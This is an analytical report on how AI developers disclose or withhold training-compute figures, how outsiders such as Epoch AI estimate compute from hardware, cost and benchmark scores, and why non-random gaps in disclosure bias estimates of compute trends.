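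Calculating training compute for the other open-weight developers also depends on whether they stated the number of training tokens. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies disclosed the size of their training data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. The first four are open-weight developers. Writer is closed, but it also stated its active parameters. An outsider can therefore calculate training compute for four of the five open-weight developers in the Index, but for only one of the eight closed ones.

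The four include Alibaba, which earned only one of the nine compute points. Meta gave no FLOP total for Llama 4, but *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a post on the LessWrong forum, contains an estimate of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the Maverick version and about 100 times that for recent frontier models.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the exception among the open-weight companies. It released the parameters of Jamba 1.6 and described its hardware in general terms, but did not disclose the size of the training data.

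Developers of closed models usually don't disclose the inputs the formula needs. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all nine compute indicators as "Not disclosed". OpenAI did quote its own o3 announcement, which says it had pushed both training compute and reasoning at inference by "an additional order of magnitude". Without a figure for the earlier model, readers can't convert that increase into an amount of compute. Outsiders have to estimate it by other methods, described under "How outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute".

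A developer's own hardware records can also correct an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek later reported that it used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, which is about 4% of the chip-hours for V3's pretraining. The estimate was therefore about five times too high, unless the chips ran far more efficiently during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, which is unlikely.

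### Whether open weights bring hardware disclosure

The Index includes only five open-weight developers. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger sample, the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Their software searched each model's description page, paper and code for terms associated with particular chips, and a language model decided unclear cases.

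The search found no indication of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. Among the rest, NVIDIA was by far the most common hardware maker, accounting for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count.

Even a positive result here provides much less information than the Index requires. It identifies the chip maker but not how many chips the developer used or for how long, so it would not support an estimate of compute. Some positive results may also be wrong, because the software treats a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as strong evidence, but instructions for running a finished model often mention CUDA too. The search may also have missed disclosures, since some developers disclose their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements that it did not cover.

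Ríos and colleagues compare their result with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for 38% of closed models. Some of those entries come from outsiders, so the share of closed developers who disclosed their hardware is below 38%. Open-weight models therefore seem to come with more hardware information than closed ones. The comparison is rough because the Ríos sample consists of popular models and Epoch's of important ones, and the two sources define a positive result differently.

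A developer that was open about one model may disclose less about a later one. DeepSeek documented the NVIDIA chips behind V3 in detail. Press reports say it trained the later V4 on a mixture of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but according to Ríos and colleagues, DeepSeek has not disclosed any training on Huawei hardware in its model cards or technical reports. This may be partly because US export controls on advanced chips make the subject sensitive for Chinese companies. Among the prominent developers in the audit, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

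Closed developers are less specific about their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been publicly linked to chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but neither has said which chips trained which model.

### Disclosure from GPT-3 to 2026

Developers sometimes disclosed training compute for closed models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface without releasing its parameters, but its 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists the training compute for every size of the model. The largest, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Readers could check this figure with the 6ND formula.

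OpenAI changed its practice with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gives no model size, hardware, training compute or account of the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons. It said it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report includes a chart of performance against compute, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's models with one another but not with other developers' models, as with o3 two years later.

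Some other developers still disclosed information about training compute. Inflection AI published a figure for Inflection-2, a closed model, in late 2023. Meta published one for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek published its chip-hours for V3 that December.

The 2024 edition of the Index also prompted several companies to disclose FLOP totals or hardware details for the first time, in the reports they wrote for it. AI21 reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for Jurassic-2, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of the three for its new flagship, Jamba, and said instead that its cloud providers had sustainability programmes. It had listed 768 NVIDIA A100s and 2,048 Google chips for Jurassic-2, but for Jamba it gave "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split. AI21 therefore disclosed less about compute for Jamba, which has open weights, than for Jurassic-2,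 which was closed.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta reported the type and number of chips for Llama 2. For Llama 4, it reported 7.38 million H100-hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. Google published documents on Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

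Some compute details were disclosed only after a model's release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the hardware details quoted above appeared that September in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported the claimed cost, which matches about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each and covers R1-Zero, R1 and the generation of some training data. It excludes the base model, V3, which took about 19 times as many chip-hours.

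The Index's overall scores also suggest a decline, though they measure it imperfectly. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. But in 2025 Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, made several old ones stricter and added companies that scored poorly. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored much higher. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports is simpler to compare. It fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

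The individual cases are better evidence than the averages because each compares the same kind of information from the same company over time. These cases, and the lack of a compute figure for any closed 2026 release in Costa's sample, make it fairly clear that disclosure at the frontier has shrunk since 2020. The decline was neither steady nor universal. Disclosure has become less detailed for open-weight models and has almost completely stopped for the leading closed models.

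### Why developers withhold the figures

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method of measuring training compute but declined to publish the result, saying that a FLOP figure combined with parameters, architecture and a summary of the training data could reveal its approach.

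The arithmetic behind Google's worry is sound. Since C ≈ 6ND, a rival who knows the compute and the number of tokens can solve for the number of active parameters:

N ≈ C / (6D)

If a company keeps its training compute, parameter count and token count secret, publishing one makes the other two easier to guess. But the compute figure reveals little as long as the token count stays private, and the Index would accept a figure rounded to one significant digit. A rival can't work out how to build a model from knowing that it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure would, however, show how heavily the company is investing in that model, and executives may well want to hide that.

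Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding a total. OpenAI mentioned safety in the GPT-4 report, and Google told the Index's researchers that specific numbers could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. A compute total reveals little about how to build a dangerous system, though architecture and training methods might help someone build one. A better safety argument is that publishing the compute behind an impressive result shows others how much they would need to spend to match it, and so could speed up a race. That argument applies mainly to the first company to reach a new level, and it is hard to separate from ordinary commercial secrecy.

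Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to say little about their training data. Wan and colleagues point to this litigation, which includes a case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The lawsuits can affect compute disclosure only indirectly. A compute figure might help someone estimate the number of training tokens, but a token count doesn't reveal which books were used. Meta, which authors have also sued, still disclosed the size of its training data. Lawsuits may make companies more cautious in general, but they explain little of why developers don't report FLOP.

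Wan and colleagues attribute differences in disclosure mainly to company choice. All 13 companies face broadly similar markets and laws, yet IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Closed developers can publish compute figures and stay in business, as Writer does. This is a good argument that companies have a choice, but it does not explain why their choices differ.

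A developer's customers may partly explain whether it reports compute. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks and may demand documentation that consumers never ask for. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21, Amazon, IBM and Writer) earned 58% of the possible compute points, compared with 11% for the other nine. That gap is wider than the one between open-weight and closed developers, but it depends even more on IBM and Writer, without which the business-focused group falls to 17%. One company that refused to take part in the Index argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company focused on business customers.

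Competition seems to be the best explanation for why frontier developers disclose so little about compute. The companies competing to build the most capable models have the most to lose from revealing their spending, while IBM and Writer give away little by publishing figures for much smaller models. The Index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), which together earned four of a possible 45 compute points. None stated a FLOP total for its flagship model, although the Forum had published instructions for calculating one.

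Competition does not explain every case, however. Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, then among the largest models in the world, but released Llama 4 nine months later without a technical report. Both models had open weights, and Meta had much the same competitors both times.

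## How outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute

When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, outsiders estimate it from other public information. Many of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, which prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's parameters and training data. If it lacks these, it uses the hardware and the length of the training run, then executives' remarks about cost, and finally the model's benchmark scores. Even so, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, of which only 44 had a compute value.

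Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP contains examples of all four methods.

| Main input | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Label on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | ByteDance's Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Hardware and duration | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Remarks about cost | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
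| Benchmark scores | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |

Epoch AI's main database grades its compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". *Estimation*, a chapter of the database's documentation, defines these grades as 90% confidence intervals, so the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, in nine cases out of ten. Llama 3.1 405B meets the standard for "Confident" because Meta reported its compute, parameters and training tokens. MedBERT, a small medical language model, is an example of "Likely" because its developers trained it for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the number format, which could change the compute fourfold.

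Taken literally, the grade "Speculative" means that GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 2 70B used, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Neither end is believable, so the grade is more useful as a warning that the estimate is uncertain than as a numerical range.

### Parameters, hardware and cost

Doubao-pro is unusual among closed models because Epoch AI could estimate both its parameter count and the size of its training data. A compute estimate based on these two quantities can still be provisional. For example, Epoch AI estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth and labelled the figure high-precision, although Meta was still training the model.

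The evidence for GPT-4's training compute is secondhand. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the run at about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilisation of about a third, which is normal, so the estimate is reasonable if the leak is accurate.

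The hardware estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is less certain. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. For example, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but outsiders can't calculate a total from that ratio without the amount for Grok 3.

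Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If training used 246 million H100 chip-hours, the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the typical 30–50%. The compute and chip-hour figures are more consistent if xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. Otherwise, at least one of them is probably inaccurate.

Reinforcement learning generally makes it harder to convert chip-hours into compute. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. A chip-hour of pretraining could therefore represent up to seven times as much compute as a chip-hour of reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows only the total chip-hours has to guess how the developer divided them between the two.

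Estimating compute from a remark about cost requires still more guesses. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed a figure near the geometric midpoint. Ordinary assumptions give a similar range. $30 million at $3 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation buys 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while $80 million at $1.50 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation buys 9.5 × 10^25.

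Sometimes a developer discloses a model's compute only relative to another model's undisclosed compute. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the company had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much, so it entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5. Without that assumption, Inflection-2.5 would not have been on the list.

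### Benchmark imputation

Benchmark imputation means inferring a model's training compute from its test scores. It works, to the extent that it does, because models with more training compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI's procedure has five steps:

1. Collect scores on tests such as GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, for models with known compute and for the models in question.
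2. Among the models with known compute, keep only those that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family.
3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores of these models against their compute.
4. Read each curve backwards, from the unknown model's score to the compute that corresponds to it.
5. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

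In its simplest form, the sigmoid is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where S is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, k is the steepness of the curve and m is the value of log C at which the score is one half. Solving for compute gives

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(S / (1 − S))

With this inverse, a rise in score from 97% to 98% moves the estimate of log C about ten times as far as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a test on which a model scores close to 100% gives a poor estimate of its compute.

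The restriction to efficient models accounts for improvements in training methods. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 score higher than older ones with the same training compute. A curve fitted to the older models would therefore overestimate the compute of a newer one. For the same reason, Epoch AI did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it applied the method to.

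To test the procedure, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves again and estimated the compute of those models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third below the known 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, more than four times the known 1.0 × 10^24.

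The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was probably too high because DeepSeek got good scores from little compute, and the method can't distinguish efficient training from training with more compute. The leading closed developers may have efficient training techniques that nobody else knows about, in which case the estimates for their models would also be too high. Epoch AI could test the method only on models with known compute, so the average error for closed models may be larger than 2.2.

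An error of that size can change whether a model appears to exceed a legal threshold. If the imputed figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 2.2 times too high, the true figure is 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the threshold.

Individual benchmarks are noisier than the median suggests. GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP. If a model scores six points above the trend for some other reason, such as better data, the compute estimate from that test will be about three times too high. Misses of this size are common. In an earlier study of aggregate benchmark scores, Epoch AI found an average error of six points when it used a sigmoid to predict scores across a tenfold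 increase in compute. Taking the median over many tests reduces the error only if the model isn't above the trend on most of them.

Outsiders might be able to estimate the minimum compute needed for a model's score more dependably than the amount its developer actually used. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 results to estimate the highest scores that models usually reach at each level of pretraining compute. The resulting curve was meant to predict scores from compute, but outsiders could read it backwards to find roughly the least pretraining compute with which anyone had reached a given score. This minimum would be useful to a regulator, but it would be too high for a developer more efficient than all those in the data.

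### Why the method fails for reasoning models

Epoch AI does not use benchmark imputation for reasoning models, because the curves relating benchmark scores to training compute don't apply to them. Extra inference compute raises these models' scores without a matching rise in training compute.

OpenAI's o1 shows how large the error could be when training compute is inferred from benchmark scores. It scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that gain would imply about 260 times as much compute. Epoch AI imputed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, so the estimate for o1 would be about 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI did not have nearly enough hardware for that in 2024. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for o1 and related models had probably taken between 1% and 30% of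 their base model's compute.

The same model can also have several scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 43 and 57 points on its combined index, depending on how much reasoning the user allows. Imputing training compute from these scores would produce very different estimates, although OpenAI trained the model only once.

Developers could partly fix the method by publishing scores at a small, stated inference budget, similar to what older models used. Outsiders could then compare models on similar terms, although reasoning training would still make a model look larger than it was. Without inference figures, they cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of more training. For this reason, Epoch AI left the compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro blank.

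### Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that the newer model had very likely used less training compute. That would break with OpenAI's earlier pattern of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5 and based its argument on costs and the constraints on OpenAI at the time.

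Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning training methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark.

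The new methods could have let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reasoning training needs specially prepared data and many experiments, which take longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

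The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also acknowledges that if OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, including that model's training would change the count.

Checking the claim requires a figure for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI has published several different ones. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, imputed from benchmark scores. But its study of OpenAI's spending estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train the model. Epoch AI calculated the cost directly from these figures because it had better evidence for the hardware than for the FLOP. Its article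 on GPT-5 uses $200 million as GPT-4.5's pretraining cost in an illustration, but a footnote suggests a cost slightly below Grok 4's, estimated at about $500 million.

The table converts these inputs to FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak, a utilisation of 40% and, for the costs, $2 per chip-hour.

| Epoch AI's evidence on GPT-4.5 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
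| $200 million of pretraining | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Geometric midpoint of the hardware ranges | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| $500 million, as an upper guide | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 5.6 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is nearly nine times the lowest. Part of that spread comes from combining extremes, because a run was unlikely to be both unusually large and unusually long. Even so, the hardware midpoint is four times the benchmark figure. Whether GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP also depends on the method. In May 2025, Epoch AI named Grok 3 the first model in its dataset above that level. But GPT-4.5 was released the same month as Grok 3, and all of the hardware and cost figures put GPT-4.5 above that level too.

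The benchmark figure is probably too low. Imputing compute from benchmark scores cannot distinguish a large run with disappointing results from a smaller, more successful one, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The hardware evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the cluster may have run inefficiently. At 21% utilisation, the smallest and shortest run in Epoch AI's ranges would match the benchmark figure.

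The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on the hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was within that limit, it used at most about half the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. But if it was near the limit, it used almost exactly as much as the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5. The claim is probably right, though the numbers on Epoch AI's own list are not enough to establish it.

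OpenAI has since published data that offer some support. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements of perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the values changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5's was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. One would expect this if OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a smaller pretraining run than it used for GPT-4.5.

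Perplexity is an imperfect proxy for compute because it also improves with better data and methods, does not account for post-training, and can shift with a change of tokenizer. The amount of test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

### The newest closed models

Grok 4, released in July 2025, appears to be the newest leading closed model with a FLOP estimate from an established source. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described its training run as the largest known. For GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, outsiders have only the comparison with GPT-4.5. Costa found no figure for any closed 2026 release in the audit. For models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, outsiders have made only informal guesses, mostly from how much hardware they think the developer has.

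In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, sshh asked Claude and GPT models about events on particular days to find where their knowledge ended. The results suggest that Anthropic built Opus 4.7 and its successors from one pretraining run, and that GPT-5.6 came from a different run than GPT-5.5. This helps analysts avoid counting one run several times, but it doesn't reveal how much compute the run used. Estimates of parameter counts from factual knowledge don't reveal this on their own either, because calculating compute also requires the number of training tokens.

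OpenAI has disclosed part of what a hardware estimate for GPT-6 Astra requires. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The article also describes the 100,000 as server racks, which would mean 72 times as many chips, but Brockman's wording makes that very unlikely. His remark implies that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on no more than 100,000 GPUs, the top of Epoch AI's range.

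Outsiders do not know how long the run lasted. OpenAI used Blackwell chips, which each have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. Sixty days at that rate would give 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4, and 120 days would give 10^27. In late 2025 You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. OpenAI may already have completed one, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many days the run took.

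## Why non-random gaps mislead trends and forecasts

Analysts can fit a compute trend only to the models that have figures. If figures were missing at random, the trend would be less precise but right on average. In practice, the gaps are concentrated among recent closed models, so the trend can be badly wrong even if it includes many models.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. The classification goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the classification with a school survey that has every student's age but lacks the weight of some students, who didn't report it.

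Let C be a model's training compute, X be what is known about every model (such as release date and type of access), and R equal 1 if the compute figure is missing.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | C, X) = P(R = 1). Every model has the same chance of a gap, as when students lose their questionnaires by accident.
- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1 | C, X) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance depends only on what is known. Older teenagers may refuse to report their weight more often, for example, but heavy and light students of the same age refuse equally often.
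- **Missing not at random:** P(R = 1 | C, X) depends on C even among models with the same X, as when obese students are too embarrassed to answer.

Data "missing at random" can have a very strong pattern, which makes the terminology confusing. The terminology has also shifted over time. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note that Rubin never mentioned "missing completely at random" in his paper, and that many later authors cite him for a stricter definition of "missing at random" than the one he gave.

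Compute figures are plainly not missing completely at random, since all the absent ones in Costa's sample belong to closed models.

It is harder to rule out that the training compute figures are missing at random, because a direct test would require the absent values. If they were, then among closed models from the same year, small training runs would lack a figure as often as large ones. That could happen if developers withheld the figure for every model as a matter of policy. But Wan and colleagues found the least openness about the models thought to have used the most compute, and a company has more reason to hide an unusually large investment than an ordinary one. The figures are therefore probably missing not at random, and Costa also considers the gaps "unlikely to be ignorable".

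### From selective disclosure to a biased trend

The argument against trusting a trend in reported figures has two premises:

1. Whether a model has a compute figure depends on its access regime and release date.
2. Access regime and release date are related to compute and capability, since leading closed models tend to be larger than open-weight ones and newer models larger than older ones.

Models with disclosed figures therefore differ systematically from models without them, so a trend fitted to the first group may not hold for both. It still might if the models without figures happen to follow the same trend.

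The harm from these gaps also depends on the question the analyst asks. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that dropping incomplete cases doesn't bias most regressions if, after adjusting for the explanatory variables, the chance that a case is complete doesn't depend on the outcome. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) note in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that this condition can be met even when an explanatory variable's value affects whether it is missing.

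Hiding the largest training runs biases the estimated growth in a regression of compute on release date, because compute is the outcome. It does not by itself bias a regression of benchmark scores on compute, where compute is the explanatory variable. That regression would be biased if developers were more secretive about models that score unusually well for their compute, which seems likely because an efficient training method is a valuable trade secret. The fitted line is also weak evidence about models trained with more compute than any published figure.

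### An invented example

Suppose developers release one open-weight and one closed model each year. Compute grows threefold a year for the open-weight models and fivefold for the closed ones, and the closed developers stop publishing figures after 2024.

| Year | Open-weight model (FLOP) | Closed model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
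| 2025 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26, unpublished |
| 2026 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27, unpublished |

The usual method fits log C = a + b × year by least squares, which gives a growth factor of 10^b a year. The factor is 3.9 with all eight models but 1.7 with only the six published figures, which is lower than the growth within either group. The published figures include large closed models only in the early years, so their later absence looks like a slowdown. Extending each trend another three years gives a nearly sixtyfold increase from the full data and less than a fivefold one from the published data.

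An analyst who notices the two groups can improve the estimate. Giving each group its own starting level but the same growth factor raises it to 3.1. Giving each group its own growth factor too recovers the correct values of 3 and 5. But the 5 comes from only two models, and it is right for 2026 only because the example assumes that nothing changed.

The estimate of 1.7 would be correct if the unpublished models had used about 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far less than the closed model of 2024 used. The six published figures don't rule this out.

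Real trends have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Yet the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but no public data show whether any run did.

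### Why reweighting fails

Survey researchers often correct for gaps by giving more weight to respondents from groups that seldom answer. This method, inverse probability weighting, weights each observed case by one divided by its chance of being observed. If two of four closed models from 2024 had compute figures, each of those two would count twice.

The method needs at least one observed case in every group. If none of the closed models from 2026 has a figure, as in Costa's sample, the chance of observing one is zero and the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Mohan and Pearl explain that without some observed cases for every combination of variables, the hidden values could be anything. This is true even if the figures are missing at random within each group.

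Analysts can merge an empty group with another, but only by assuming much of what they want to estimate. If they merge closed models from 2026 with open-weight models from the same year, they assume the two are equally large, and if they merge them with closed models from 2024, they assume compute stayed constant over time, even though they are trying to estimate its growth.

Non-random gaps do not distort every estimate. In the invented example, the growth of open-weight models is threefold a year regardless of what closed developers withhold. Mohan and Pearl show more generally that analysts can estimate some quantities correctly from data missing not at random, depending on what causes the gaps.

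### Imputing compute from scores

Estimating undisclosed compute from benchmark scores would fill many of the gaps, but using those estimates to study how scores depend on compute is circular.

Suppose an analyst fits a curve that predicts score from compute for eight models with known compute, then uses it in reverse to estimate compute for 19 others from their scores. The 19 new points lie exactly on the curve, so they leave it unchanged but make it look far better supported. If the curve is a sigmoid fitted as a straight line on the log-odds scale, the total squared error stays the same, but the analyst now divides it by 25 instead of 6 (the number of models minus the two fitted parameters). The typical error therefore appears to fall by about half, even though the imputed values add no evidence about compute.

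In practice, Epoch AI takes the median over several benchmarks, so the imputed points scatter a little around each curve. The circularity remains, and Epoch AI's documentation advises users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute. Users can identify them because the database labels each figure's estimation method.

The same problem affects comparisons of efficiency. An analyst who uses imputed figures to test whether closed developers train more efficiently will find that they don't, because the imputation assumes equal efficiency.

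A trend of compute over time avoids this circularity, but it will be too steep if the curve is outdated and overestimates the compute of newer models.

### Bounds, sensitivity analysis and multiple imputation

The most cautious approach is to calculate every answer the data allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the method for a proportion. The share of models above a compute threshold T is

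P(C > T) = P(C > T | figure) × P(figure) + P(C > T | no figure) × P(no figure)

The data supply everything needed to calculate P(C > T) except P(C > T | no figure), which must lie between 0 and 1. The highest and lowest possible values of P(C > T) therefore differ by the share of models without a figure. For Costa's closed models, this gap is 19/27, or 70 percentage points. Adding more closed models would narrow it only if a larger share of them had figures.

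Without added assumptions, the bounds on a growth rate are infinitely wide, because the data don't limit how large an undisclosed training run can be. The analyst has to take a limit from another source, such as the developer's computing capacity, which a run can't exceed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of that capacity for five leading developers.

Suppose hardware evidence puts both unpublished models in the invented example between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Annual growth across all eight models is then between 1.4-fold and 5.5-fold. If the analyst also assumes that no later closed model used less compute than the one from 2024, the lower bound rises to 2.2-fold. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The extra assumption seems safe, but OpenAI probably violated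 it by training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

A range of 1.4 to 5.5 is a poor basis for planning data centres, but it does rule out a standstill. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early version of such bounds in 1954, later considered them too wide to be useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) argues more generally that we can learn something valuable from data that don't determine an exact answer. An analyst who gives a narrower range should state the reason for it.

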